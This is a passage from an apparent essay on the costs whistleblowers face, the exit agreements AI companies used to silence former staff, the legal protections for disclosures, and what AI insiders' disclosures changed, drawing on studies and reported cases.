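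Retaliation can cut off whistleblowers' access to information even when they keep their jobs, because an employee who is given no work soon stops learning what the company is doing. In 2001 Sherron Watkins, a vice-president at Enron, warned the chairman, Kenneth Lay, about the company's accounts. *Whistleblowers Need Not Apply* (Eisenstadt and Pacella, 2018) reports that Lay assured her he would fix the problem, then asked the company's law firm how he could fire her. Watkins remained at Enron, but executives moved her office and refused to give her work.

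Whistleblowers usually run out of money gradually. In the survey by Kenny and colleagues, four in ten of those who answered a question about time had spent more than 1,000 hours on their disclosures, or about six months of full-time work. Interviewees said the expense pushed them and their lawyers to settle with the employer instead of continuing to fight the wrongdoing.

Blacklisting threatens a former insider's standing as an expert. If no other AI developer will hire Marta, the test engineer, she won't be able to compare how two companies test their models, and her inside knowledge won't extend past the month she resigned.

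### How often employers retaliate

In a 2011 survey of American workers summarised by the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, 22% of those who had reported wrongdoing at work said they experienced retaliation. The figure is old but a useful baseline, since it presumably includes many people who told a supervisor about something minor and heard no more of it. Studies of people who took serious allegations further find much higher rates.

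| Study | People studied | What employers did | Later careers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck and colleagues | 17 named employees who exposed alleged frauds at large US companies | 82% lost their jobs, quit under pressure or lost duties | Not compared with colleagues' |
| Kenny and colleagues | 92 whistleblowers who had left their roles | 63% reported dismissal and 62% demotion | Earnings fell for 40 of the 60 who gave figures |
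| Dey and colleagues | Up to 1,168 employees who sued under the False Claims Act, with 89 career histories | Firing was 37% of recorded responses | 52% had an equal or better next job |
| Beri and Baker | 30 famous cases | Retaliation in 57–67% | Harmed in 43–57%, helped in 17–30% |

The 82% figure represents 14 people. It excludes employees who exposed fraud anonymously, some of whom presumably kept their jobs because their employers couldn't identify them.

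Beri and Baker give ranges because public accounts of the 30 cases they studied are incomplete. They were sure of retaliation in 17 cases and could not rule it out in three more. Harassment was the most common form, followed by dismissal. Four people, including the nuclear executive Arnold Gundersen, received death threats.

The 37% for firings in the study by Dey and colleagues is lower than the other figures partly because it is a share of recorded responses rather than of people. The researchers read the complaints of 897 employees who had raised the matter internally before suing. Some described several kinds of punishment, so the study recorded 1,355 responses, of which 505 were firings. That means about 56% of the 897 employees were fired, close to the 63% in the survey by Kenny and colleagues. Another 275, or 31%, described no retaliation.

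These studies roughly agree that an employee who takes a serious complaint outside the company will more likely than not suffer for it at work, and has about an even chance of losing the job. Their findings differ much more on what happens afterwards.

### Why the later careers look so different

Kenny and colleagues found that respondents who had been out of work were jobless for an average of three and a half years. Across all 92 respondents, lost earnings and new expenses averaged £24,817 a year. The expenses included lawyers, medical care and retraining. Ten of the 40 people who estimated their legal bills had spent more than £100,000.

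The 89 people whose careers Dey and colleagues traced on a professional networking site recovered much faster, taking 1.1 years on average to start another job. Thirty-one percent found a better job, 21% an equivalent one and 10% a worse one, while 21% became self-employed and the remaining profiles had too little information to judge. About eight years after they sued, 58% had a job at least as good as the one they held at the accused company.

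Much of this difference comes from how the researchers found people. Kenny's team studied only people who had left their roles, so their results cannot show how often whistleblowers lose their jobs. They also recruited mainly through advocacy groups and personal contacts, and more of the survey's respondents came from public service than from private companies. The researchers suggest they may have underestimated the costs, because people in touch with such groups have more support than most. But someone who found a good job within a month has little reason to contact a support group, so the sample could just as easily exaggerate the costs.

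The networking site has the opposite problem, because people keep a profile up to date when they have a career to show or want another job, and those who have given up looking may not have a profile at all. All 89 had also worked for listed companies, whose former employees may find work more easily than a nurse from a small clinic would.

Fame distorts the outcomes of the 30 cases that Beri and Baker collected in both directions. A company may fight harder against a famous employee, but a publisher or campaign group is also more likely to offer that person work. Beri and Baker's example of a career that whistleblowing helped is Erin Brockovich. She received $2.5 million from the case that made her famous and still works as a clean-water activist, but she was an outsider with no job at the accused company to lose.

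Only Dey and colleagues used a comparison group. They matched 86 of the whistleblowers with 86 colleagues of similar age and position at the same companies, and found that the whistleblowers' incomes were between 7.3% and 8.6% lower over the next one, five and ten years. Of the 60 people who gave earnings figures to Kenny's team, 40 earned less than before they spoke up and 11 earned more. Some of the 40 would have lost income even if they had stayed silent, which is why a comparison group matters.

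However, Dey and colleagues had no data on individual earnings, so they looked up whistleblowers' addresses in public records and used the median income of each neighbourhood instead. If an engineer lost a $150,000 job and took one that paid $90,000 but stayed in her house, the study would record no loss. It would record a loss if she found an equally good job but sold the house to pay her lawyer and moved to a poorer neighbourhood. Economists often use neighbourhood income this way, and it works tolerably for large groups, but it is an imprecise way to measure the effect of a single event on 86 people. Among all 1,168 whistleblowers, without a comparison group, neighbourhood income hardly changed, from $75,592 in the year before the lawsuit to $75,556 in the year after.

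The true average loss of earnings is probably larger than 8.6%, because people can lose a lot of income without moving house. But it is probably much smaller than the losses in the survey by Kenny and colleagues, at least for private-sector employees. Both studies include people who found similar work within a year and people who never did, and an average hides that difference.

### What a reward would cover

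Dey and colleagues estimated that an employee who sues under the False Claims Act can expect a reward of about $140,000. They multiplied the chance of a settlement (18.5%) by the average settlement ($3.8 million) and the whistleblower's usual share (about 20%).

An income 8.6% lower costs the average whistleblower about $6,500 a year, so a $140,000 reward would cover about 21 years of losses. For the people in the survey by Kenny and colleagues whose incomes fell, lost pay and expenses together averaged $76,291 a year, so the same reward would cover less than two years.

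The delay makes the second case worse, because successful whistleblowers received their money an average of four years after filing. By then, someone losing $76,291 a year would have lost about $305,000 and would have needed savings or loans to get by until the money arrived.

The $140,000 estimate may be too low. The $3.8 million figure seems to include courts and years in which no case settled, so multiplying it by the chance of a settlement counts the failures twice. According to the same paper, 5,138 suits brought in $18.3 billion, or about $3.6 million per suit filed. A fifth of that is roughly $700,000, which would cover about nine years of the larger loss, before tax and legal fees.

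But most of the suits ended without a settlement, and a few very large settlements account for much of the money, so neither average describes what a typical whistleblower receives. Many of the people Kenny's team surveyed also could not get a reward, because no programme covered the kind of wrongdoing they had reported.

### Who bears the cost

In *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, a summary of their research, Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos wrote that rank-and-file staff bore most of the financial cost, while middle and upper managers did not appear to suffer much.

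The full paper supports this only for upper managers. Compared with their colleagues, rank-and-file whistleblowers saw neighbourhood income fall by about 7.5% to 9.5%, and middle managers by about 7% to 9%. The middle managers' first-year figure was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Middle managers were also more likely than their colleagues to face court judgments over debts. But rank-and-file staff waited longest for another job, averaging 1.4 years compared with 0.9 for middle managers, and they probably have less in savings to live on while they wait.

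Neighbourhood income did not fall for upper managers, but there were only six in the sample, and none found a next job as good as the last. Three became self-employed. One possible explanation is that executives can lose their salaries and keep their houses, so the loss would not show up in a study that measures income by address. They may also have lost their influence in the industry.

Savings also seem to have mattered for the whistleblowers Kenny and colleagues interviewed. Only three of 58 said they had no trouble with the costs of speaking up, and two of those were comfortably off and at retirement age. A senior AI researcher with valuable shares could also afford several years without work, but a contractor on an hourly wage could not.

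Speaking up can affect health as well as income. About two-thirds of the people surveyed by Kenny and colleagues said their mental health had become worse, and about as many said the same of their physical health. Dey and colleagues found no increase in whistleblowers' divorces, traffic offences or legal trouble relative to their coworkers, but without access to medical records they could not check for depression or anxiety. People who are ill or exhausted are less able to prepare testimony or answer a journalist's questions, even if they can pay their bills.

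### Getting hired again

Employers seem hesitant to hire former whistleblowers. In *Stuck between a Rock and a Hard Place*, Braun, Fisher and colleagues (2021) asked accounting professionals to assess a strong job candidate before and after learning that the person had once been a whistleblower. The professionals became less willing to recommend the candidate after learning this.

Participants were even harder on candidates who had discovered wrongdoing and said nothing. When a superior had done nothing about a candidate's report, participants preferred the candidate who then went outside the company to the one who let the matter drop. This suggests that accountants respect whistleblowing more than its reputation implies. In real hiring, though, an employer can find a whistleblower's name in a news report but has no such record of a candidate who kept quiet. The experiment also measured only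 what people said they would recommend, and other professions may care less about reporting misconduct.

Of the 77 people who told Kenny and colleagues whether their industry had blacklisted them, 22 said it had not. Forty-nine said they had seen written proof and 16 said they had verbal proof, with some reporting both. In formal blacklisting, there is a list of names. Informal blacklisting happens by word of mouth, when one manager phones another and the candidate never gets an interview.

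In 2009 Britain's data protection regulator found a formal blacklist of more than 3,200 construction workers, according to *Job Applicants*, a page by the British whistleblowing charity Protect. Some had raised concerns, while others had been active in trade unions, so the total doesn't show how many were whistleblowers. Alan Wainwright, a manager who had objected to construction firms keeping such records, said he applied unsuccessfully for more than 150 jobs in 18 months. He and other workers sued 30 employers, most of which settled.

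Career damage caused by word of mouth is much harder to prove. After leaving Facebook, where she had led work on election integrity, Yaël Eisenstat published an article in 2019 accusing the company of letting political operatives mislead voters with targeted advertisements. She says her career then stalled for years, according to HR Grapevine's *Whistleblowers blow whistle on consequences of whistleblowing* (2025). Facebook's owner, Meta, has said that its policies were meant to avoid censoring political speech. Facebook could no longer dismiss Eisenstat, but leaving had not protected her prospects with other employers.

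American law does little to protect whistleblowers from being rejected by new employers for having spoken up. Civil rights law protects someone whom one bank refuses to hire because she complained of sex discrimination at another. Eisenstadt and Pacella found no comparable protection for applicants in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the Dodd-Frank Act or the False Claims Act, the laws that many corporate whistleblowers depend on. They propose copying civil rights law's wording on job applicants into these statutes, according to Fox School of Business' *Are Whistleblowers in Legal Danger?*.

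Even then, an applicant would have to show why an employer turned her down, and rejection letters seldom give a reason. The change would probably help most when someone has put the reason in writing, as the British construction firms did.

A former employer can also harm people who have left by speaking badly of them. David Felten, a doctor in Michigan, alleged that his former hospital blacklisted him after he reported illegal payments for patient referrals and lost his job. In 2021 an appeals court revived his claim, holding that the False Claims Act covers retaliation after employment ends, according to Bloomberg Law's *False Claims Act’s Armor Follows Worker After Firing, Court Says* (2021). Another appeals court had ruled the opposite in 2018 (JD Supra, 2021), so a former employee's protection could depend on where she sues.

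British law has a similar gap. In April 2025 the Court of Appeal ruled that whistleblower protection does not cover external job applicants, according to ICLR's *Sullivan v Isle of Wight Council* (2025). The applicant had made allegations about a member of her interview panel, not about a former employer. Protect notes an exception for jobs in the National Health Service, which has been barred since 2018 from rejecting applicants for being whistleblowers.

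The fear of never working again can silence people before they have gained any influence. Eisenstadt asked 22 business students what they would do if their employer were hiding toxic waste on land it was about to sell. Only one said he would report it. Nearly all of them said they were influenced most by the fear of losing the job and being unable to find another. A classroom exercise is weak evidence of what people do at work, but these students had this fear before most of them had started a career.

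### Starting again in the same field or another

About eight years after suing, 42% of the 89 whistleblowers whose career histories Dey and colleagues collected worked in a different industry, 44% worked in the same one, and the rest were unclear. Some of the 42% would have moved anyway. These figures don't support Eisenstadt and Pacella's claim that most whistleblowers never work in their field again. The pharmaceutical study comes much closer to their claim. Only two of its 22 insiders stayed in the industry, perhaps because other drug companies could easily learn who had brought the suits.

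Recovery can take a long time even for those who manage it. Hennequin (2023) collected the career stories of 11 French whistleblowers in *Whistleblowing as a Career Crisis* and divided the recovery process into six stages. The first three are the event, a period of suspension she calls a moratorium, and a reassessment of what to do next. People looked for work only after these stages, then entered a new job and eventually settled into it.

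Anyone who loses a job may go through something similar, but Hennequin found that whistleblowers also had particular problems with isolation, their reputations and trust in the business world. She concluded that they needed outside support to return to work. Her study included only 11 people, so it can describe how careers recover but not how often they do.

*Whistleblowing and resilience* follows a whistleblower in French football from 1993 to 2011. People in the sport long regarded him as an informer, and it took him most of two decades to make a comeback in his profession. Fans took part in the reprisals against him but later helped restore his reputation.

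A whistleblower's choice of field can affect their influence more than their salary does. Kenny and colleagues found that 29 of their 92 respondents had tried to retrain or get more education, and retraining cost those who did it about £16,000 on average. Retraining can restore a whistleblower's income but also take them away from the subject they know best.

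## Agreements and pressures that keep former employees silent

Contracts a former employee signed can prevent her from discussing her subject, even if she has kept up with it. Others stay quiet although no contract stops them.

### What each kind of agreement forbids

Employees usually sign a confidentiality agreement covering private information when they join a company. When they leave, the company tends to ask for a non-disparagement agreement, which covers criticism.

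Suppose Marta, the test engineer, wants to tell a reporter that managers cut the safety test to one week, which is both private and critical of the managers. She also wants to mention in a lecture that the full test takes four weeks, which is private but doesn't reflect badly on anyone. And she wants to write that the safety report on the company's website is careless, which criticizes a public document.

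| What Marta has signed | "Managers cut the test to one week" | "The full test takes four weeks" | "The published report is careless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither agreement | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Confidentiality only | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Non-disparagement only | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Both agreements | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Even if a former employee has signed nothing, the law forbids her to reveal trade secrets or defame anyone. If she has signed only a confidentiality agreement, she can say that she no longer trusts the company, but she has to leave out her best evidence. If she has also signed a non-disparagement agreement, she can't say even that, and people may take her silence for approval.

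### How shares can enforce a promise of silence

AI developers pay staff partly in shares, which vest (become the employee's own) after a set period of work. While a company is private, employees can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale, called a tender offer.

To enforce an ordinary promise of silence, a company has to sue, prove that the former employee broke the promise and show what it lost, and the lawsuit draws attention to the criticism. If the contract lets the company cancel vested shares, it can do so without suing, and the former employee has to sue to get them back. The company could also let the former employee keep the shares but exclude her from every tender offer, so that she would own perhaps $2 million on paper but couldn't use it to pay a lawyer.

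Employees who stay silent in return for severance pay at least get something new, while those who do so to protect their vested shares only keep what they have already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening employees' vested shares was "egregious and unusual".

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Since at least 2017, OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a forum post that the researcher Adam Scholl co-wrote. From 2019 the company also threatened to take away the vested shares of anyone who refused. Signers were liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur" if they broke the agreement, and they had to keep the agreement itself secret.

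Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI for two years, resigned in April 2024. He refused to sign the exit agreement because he wanted to stay free to criticise the company, although he wasn't yet sure what he would say. On 11 May he wrote in an online discussion that the shares he was giving up were about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets later valued them at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI insiders who raise concerns. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still applied.

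On 17 May, Piper (2024) published the first public description of OpenAI's exit agreement in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. Two leaders of the company's safety research had resigned that week, and people were already wondering why those who left said so little. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised the next day. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the provision allowing it to do so.

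On 22 May Vox published some of the documents. A letter signed by Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave people 60 days to sign or lose their vested shares. In two cases the papers expired after seven days, and the company resisted requests for more time to find a lawyer. One former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped mentioning canceling his vested shares and told him it would exclude him from future tender offers.

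In April 2023, Altman signed the documents that gave the company these powers. His signature does not prove that he knew about them, because executives sign many papers they have not read closely. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor, stated in a court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew (Fortune, 2025).

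On the day the documents came out, OpenAI promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing ones, unless the company had also agreed not to criticise them. It also said that it would never take vested shares from people who had refused to sign, so Kokotajlo could keep his.

This is one of the clearer cases of insiders influencing an AI company. The practice had lasted for years and ended within a week of the first article. Kwon told staff that his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier, so OpenAI might have changed the papers anyway. But it had still been pressing people to sign that spring. How much each person contributed to the change is harder to determine. Kokotajlo publicly refused to sign, other former employees gave Piper the documents, and AIWI notes that nobody has confirmed whether his comment prompted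 her reporting.

Anthropic had similar terms in some of its severance agreements. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones.

That month whistleblowers from OpenAI also complained to the SEC. They alleged that staff had needed the company's permission to give confidential information to federal authorities and had signed away their right to a whistleblower award. The Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported that their letter to the SEC's chair was dated 1 July. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, which are reports for which the law forbids retaliation.

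Senator Chuck Grassley took up the complaint in a letter to Altman, asking how many employees since 2023 had requested permission to speak to federal authorities and whether OpenAI had granted it (Grassley, 2024). The SEC has not announced any action on the complaint. Because it investigates in private, it may have investigated and found nothing, or it may not have investigated at all.

### Who has been released

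Scholl and his co-author estimated that more than 500 people might have signed OpenAI's agreement, and found only five who had publicly reported being free of it. They were especially worried about former employees who had gone on to test AI models or advise governments, because the public could not tell whether these people were free to criticise OpenAI.

The number of people released is almost certainly much higher than five. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI confirmed it was releasing most past employees. In the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, Piper wrote that she had been in touch with about half a dozen people she had interviewed before the change, and that OpenAI had released all of them. People who left before 2019 did not reliably receive an email but could get a release by asking. She knew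 of no exceptions apart from mutual agreements, such as the one with Ilya Sutskever, the company's former chief scientist.

One commenter explained why others might not have announced their release. The email freed him to criticise OpenAI, but he thought he still could not admit that the agreement existed. He wrote to the company for permission, and it agreed. In some emails, OpenAI said only that it did "not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than cancelling it.

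Many of these people may never have felt silenced. One former employee, who had moved to METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had assumed that the agreement did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. Lawyers later advised that it was probably unenforceable. But a cautious person may obey an unenforceable clause for years, because the only sure way to test it is to break it and see what the company does.

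### Reports that no contract can forbid

Joseph Macktal, the electrician mentioned earlier, worked for the contractor Brown & Root on the Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas. He lost his job in 1986 and complained to the Labor Department that the company had punished him for raising safety problems. The next year he settled for $35,000 and promised not to testify voluntarily about the plant before the nuclear regulator.

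In 1989 the Secretary of Labor ruled that this promise was void because it kept safety information from the government. The Secretary tried to leave the rest of the settlement in force, but an appeals court ruled in 1991 that the Secretary could not strike out one term and impose the others on the parties. The department eventually rejected the whole settlement and reopened the case, which Macktal lost. He mainly influenced other people's contracts, because in 1990 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission banned such clauses throughout the industry.

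The SEC adopted a similar rule in 2011. The rule prohibits anyone from impeding a person's direct communication with the agency about a possible violation of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015, KBR, the successor to Macktal's employer, became the first company fined under the rule. KBR had warned witnesses in internal investigations that it might discipline them for discussing the matter without its lawyers' approval. The SEC fined KBR $130,000, although the agency knew of nobody the warning had stopped.

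Later fines have been much larger. In 2023 the investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million. It had withheld deferred pay, worth millions to some, from departing employees until they declared that they had filed no complaints with the government. OpenAI used vested shares in a similar way. In January 2024 a J.P. Morgan company paid $18 million over agreements that stopped clients from voluntarily contacting the SEC. The SEC has applied the rule to private companies too, so OpenAI would not be exempt because it is private. But $18 million is about 0.02% of the $80 billion that OpenAI was worth when its agreements became public, so a fine alone might not deter a company of that size.

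The rule also protects only reports to the SEC about possible securities violations. Suppose Marta's company told investors that it tests every model for four weeks. She can report the one-week test to the SEC because misleading investors may break securities law. The rule does not protect her if she gives the same memo to a newspaper. It also does not apply if the company never mentioned the test to investors, even if the model is dangerous.

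Californian law similarly protects whistleblowers who go to the government or complain inside the company, but not those who go to the press or another private organisation, according to Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his view that disclosures to outside safety groups probably should not have legal protection.

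### Meta and Sarah Wynn-Williams

Sarah Wynn-Williams was a policy director at Facebook, now Meta, until the company dismissed her in 2017. She signed a severance agreement with a non-disparagement clause. In April 2024 she filed a complaint with the SEC, and in March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a memoir accusing executives of sexual harassment and of working with the Chinese government on censorship tools. Meta called the book a mix of old claims and false accusations, and said it had dismissed her for poor performance and toxic behaviour.

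Meta went to arbitration, a private alternative to court. The day after publication, an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book and disparaging the company. He did not decide whether her claims were true, because a non-disparagement clause can forbid even true statements.

The order did not bind Wynn-Williams's publisher, which kept selling the book. It sold about 60,000 copies in its first week in the United States and topped the *New York Times* list. The publicity from Meta's action probably helped sales. Wynn-Williams could not give interviews about the book, but she testified to a Senate subcommittee that April. In September a British member of parliament said that Wynn-Williams faced a penalty of $50,000 for each breach and was close to bankruptcy. Meta replied that she had not had to pay anything so far.

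Her allegations reached the public despite the clause, but it largely prevented her from answering questions about them. It was still in force more than seven years after she left, when much of her inside knowledge was old.

### Searches for leakers

An employee who fears breaching her contract and retaliation from her employer can talk to a journalist anonymously. AIWI counted 16 such cases at AI and technology companies between March 2025 and February 2026, including six at OpenAI and five at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. But companies can narrow down who spoke. According to AIWI, insiders disclosed in February 2026 that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff emails, documents and messages. The team gave it news articles containing leaked information, and it identified which employees had access to that information.

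A few details can identify a source. Suppose an article quotes a memo that 40 people opened and describes a meeting that 12 people attended. If only three people did both, the company has three suspects, and an innocent colleague may be one of them. The source could leave out the meeting to protect herself, but then readers would have less reason to believe her.

Companies also fire employees accused of leaking. In early 2025 Meta fired about 20 employees for leaking. In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a brainstorming document about safety with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive.

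A similar dispute began around 1 October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It accused them of giving confidential information to an outside safety organisation. At least some of the information concerned the design of OpenAI's computing infrastructure, according to a Bloomberg report that Nolan cites. A congressman said the company seemed to be firing whistleblowers, but this claim is hard to judge because neither side has published what the three shared.

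In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time. They said their former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". OpenAI answered that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

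The firings should mainly deter people who were thinking of breaking the rules, provided the rules were clear. If the rules were vague, careful employees may also stop having conversations that the company allows. Either way, an outside evaluator would lose useful contacts, at least for a while.

### Shares, jobs and friends

Former employees who still hold shares can also have a financial reason to keep quiet, since they lose money if their criticism lowers the company's value. They cannot always sell. The former employee at METR wanted to avoid a conflict of interest, but OpenAI offered few chances to sell and did not allow her to give the shares away. In 2021 she made a binding pledge to donate 80% of them instead, and she sold them when she could.

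Unsold shares do not silence every former employee. Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 with about $700,000 in shares that he could not sell until some time after the company's stock market flotation. *‘I’m just stuck’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the shares were a huge part of his net worth. The morning after he left, he publicly advised his former colleagues to sell when they could, because he thought AI companies were overvalued. His warning was about investors' money, though, and he might find it more awkward to accuse AI companies of endangering the public, because he was starting a business that would sell them training data.

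AI safety has few large employers and few large funders. The biggest donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic. A researcher who lives on grants may avoid criticising a company that her funder likes, and may be just as reluctant to defend one that her funder dislikes. Nobody seems to have measured how often either happens.

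The careers of known critics suggest that the pressure to stay silent is weaker than it might appear. Of the seven people who signed the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter by name, which asked AI companies to let staff speak about risks, two former OpenAI employees later worked at Anthropic. Neel Nanda, who signed while at Google DeepMind, still leads a team there. But these are highly skilled researchers, and an ordinary engineer may have fewer job offers. People who move to a competitor may also avoid criticising their new employer instead of their old one.

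Friendship is a less visible pressure. Holly Elmore, the campaigner quoted earlier, argued that people defer to friends at AI companies. The former employee at METR said more concretely that a company could make life harder for a critic's colleagues or become less willing to collaborate on research. She ranked such informal powers among the biggest obstacles to criticism, along with confidentiality agreements and researchers' wish to seem neutral. She said that fear of a financial penalty under the non-disparagement agreement had never affected her decisions. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that OpenAI's reversal in 2024 removed only part of the problem.

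### The companies' case for secrecy

AI companies have secrets worth protecting. A method that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop may fit on a few pages, and a competitor who reads them can skip the expense. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's files on AI chips and data centres while secretly involved with technology companies in China.

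Leaks can also make AI more dangerous. An employee who reveals how to get around a model's safeguards to prove that they are weak also informs criminals. Details of a company's computer systems could help someone steal the model. Staff also write more candid memos when they trust one another to keep them private, so frequent leaks could leave investigators with less written evidence.

These arguments support confidentiality agreements, but they don't justify stopping Marta from criticising a report on the company's own website. Defenders of non-disparagement clauses usually say they let two sides end a dispute and move on. That makes some sense when both sides make the promise and the employee receives something for it. It doesn't explain why OpenAI asked for lifelong silence from people it had no dispute with, and told them to keep the request secret.

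Private information about safety is the hardest material to classify. An outside evaluator may recognise a danger from a log of a model's misbehaviour, but a competitor could also learn from it how the company trains its models. The company can reasonably insist on choosing who sees the log, but this also lets it control what evaluators learn about its failures. One compromise is to let employees take such material to a regulator or an approved evaluator who must keep it confidential. The former employee at METR favoured clear protection for staff who report safety concerns, even when they have to reveal confidential information.

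## What AI insiders have said and what changed afterwards

Few AI insiders have been able to take private safety information to a regulator or an approved evaluator. Most have gone to journalists, legislators or social media instead. Companies and governments have often made changes soon afterwards, but it is much harder to tell how many the insiders caused.

Four questions help in judging an insider's influence. What did the insider disclose that outsiders didn't already know? What changed afterwards? Did the people who made the change cite the disclosure? Would they probably have made it anyway, because they had already started or others were pressing for it?

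Dates are the best check on whether a disclosure led to a change, since a bill introduced in May cannot result from a disclosure in September. Decision-makers' statements are weaker evidence, because a senator may cite a whistleblower to promote a bill he had already written, and a company may give in to one without admitting it. Few cases are as clear as OpenAI's reversal on exit agreements, which came within a week of the first article about them.

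### Google, Facebook and Microsoft

MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that Google forced out Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, on 2 December 2020 after a long dispute over a research paper. Google said she had resigned. The paper described the risks of large language models, the technology that later powered ChatGPT, and much of it drew on published research. The new information was that senior managers had told her to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it, according to AIWI's *Timnit Gebru*.

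By 15 December about 6,900 people, including more than 2,600 Google employees, had signed a petition against Gebru's dismissal. Google's chief executive apologised to staff and promised a review. In February 2021 the company announced new procedures for handling sensitive departures and approving research. It linked these to the review of her exit, so she almost certainly influenced them.

Google also put its responsible-AI teams under a single executive that month, but this was less clearly a success for Gebru. The same week, it fired Margaret Mitchell, the ethics team's other leader, accusing her of moving confidential files out of the company. Google and its competitors went on building larger language models.

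Frances Haugen, a product manager, left Facebook in 2021 with copies of thousands of pages of internal documents. She gave them to the SEC and the *Wall Street Journal*, which began publishing articles about them that September. Some of the documents described research in which teenage girls said that Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies. Two weeks after the first article, Facebook paused work on a version of Instagram for children under 13. It disputed the newspaper's account of the research and said it wanted time to consult parents and experts.

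Forty-four attorneys general had asked Facebook in May to drop its plan for the product, but it carried on until the documents came out. In November a group of state attorneys general began investigating Instagram and cited the reports about the company's own research. Dozens of states sued in 2023. Haugen's documents did well on all four questions, mainly because officials could read them instead of relying on her word.

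Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, found in December 2023 that he could get the company's AI image generator to produce violent and sexualised pictures. He complained internally, then wrote to senators and, in March 2024, to Microsoft's board and the Federal Trade Commission. Within days of a CNBC report on his letters, Microsoft blocked several of the prompts he had used. The company had known about his complaint for three months, so the publicity probably caused the fix. However, the product stayed on the market, and journalists could still produce bloody images with other prompts.

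### Former OpenAI staff in 2024 and 2025

After OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, he published a 165-page paper on 4 June 2024. It predicted how AI would progress from OpenAI's GPT-4 model to systems far more capable than people. Many AI researchers and investors read it. But it consisted mostly of forecasts and arguments, not disclosures about OpenAI, and it is hard to link any particular government decision to it.

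On the same day, 13 people, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published the "Right to Warn" letter. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. They warned of dangers ranging from misinformation to human extinction, and said confidentiality agreements prevented them from telling the public more. According to AIWI, they asked AI companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements, set up anonymous reporting, support open criticism, and not retaliate against staff who revealed confidential information about risks.

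OpenAI had already done some of what the letter demanded. It had opened an anonymous hotline in April and promised in May to drop its non-disparagement clauses. In October it published its policy on raising concerns, but said it had "long had" one. Five senators wrote to Sam Altman in July, though they were responding mainly to news about the exit agreements and a complaint to the SEC. The best evidence that the letter itself mattered comes from California, where experts advising the governor referred to its demands in a report that legislators later used when writing an AI law.

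Some of the same people then opposed OpenAI's plan to remove its business from the control of the nonprofit that founded it. In April 2025, 12 former employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, asked to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. They said that OpenAI had used the nonprofit's control to recruit staff and reassure them about safety. Later that month, several former employees joined Nobel laureates and law professors in asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan.

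On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, a decision it said it made after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the two attorneys general. Both attorneys general had been looking into the plan for months and could have gone to court to block it. Musk and a coalition of Californian charities were also fighting it. The former employees could describe what managers had promised staff, which few other opponents could do. They probably strengthened a case that others would have made without them. OpenAI finished restructuring that October. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint the new company's board, although it owned only about a quarter of the shares.

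### Two resignations in February 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February 2026 and published his letter to colleagues. He wrote that the world was in peril from several connected crises, and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to act on one's values. He did not describe any particular decision by Anthropic. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), an article on a personal blog, reports that the post reached about a million people. Anthropic made no visible change in response, and the letter gave little indication of what he wanted it to change.

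Two days later the economist Zoë Hitzig, who had just resigned from OpenAI, wrote an article in the *New York Times* criticising its decision to show advertisements in ChatGPT. People had told the chatbot about their illnesses and their beliefs, and she feared that relying on advertising would put the company under pressure to exploit that information. She suggested other ways to pay for free access, such as charging businesses more. OpenAI said that advertisements would not affect the chatbot's answers and that it would keep conversations private from advertisers.

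OpenAI did not cancel the advertisements. Hitzig's argument was much more specific than Sharma's, but the plan was already public, so she gave a reason to object to it but no new facts. Her article may still be useful later, since readers can check whether OpenAI keeps its promises.

### Jacob Coxon

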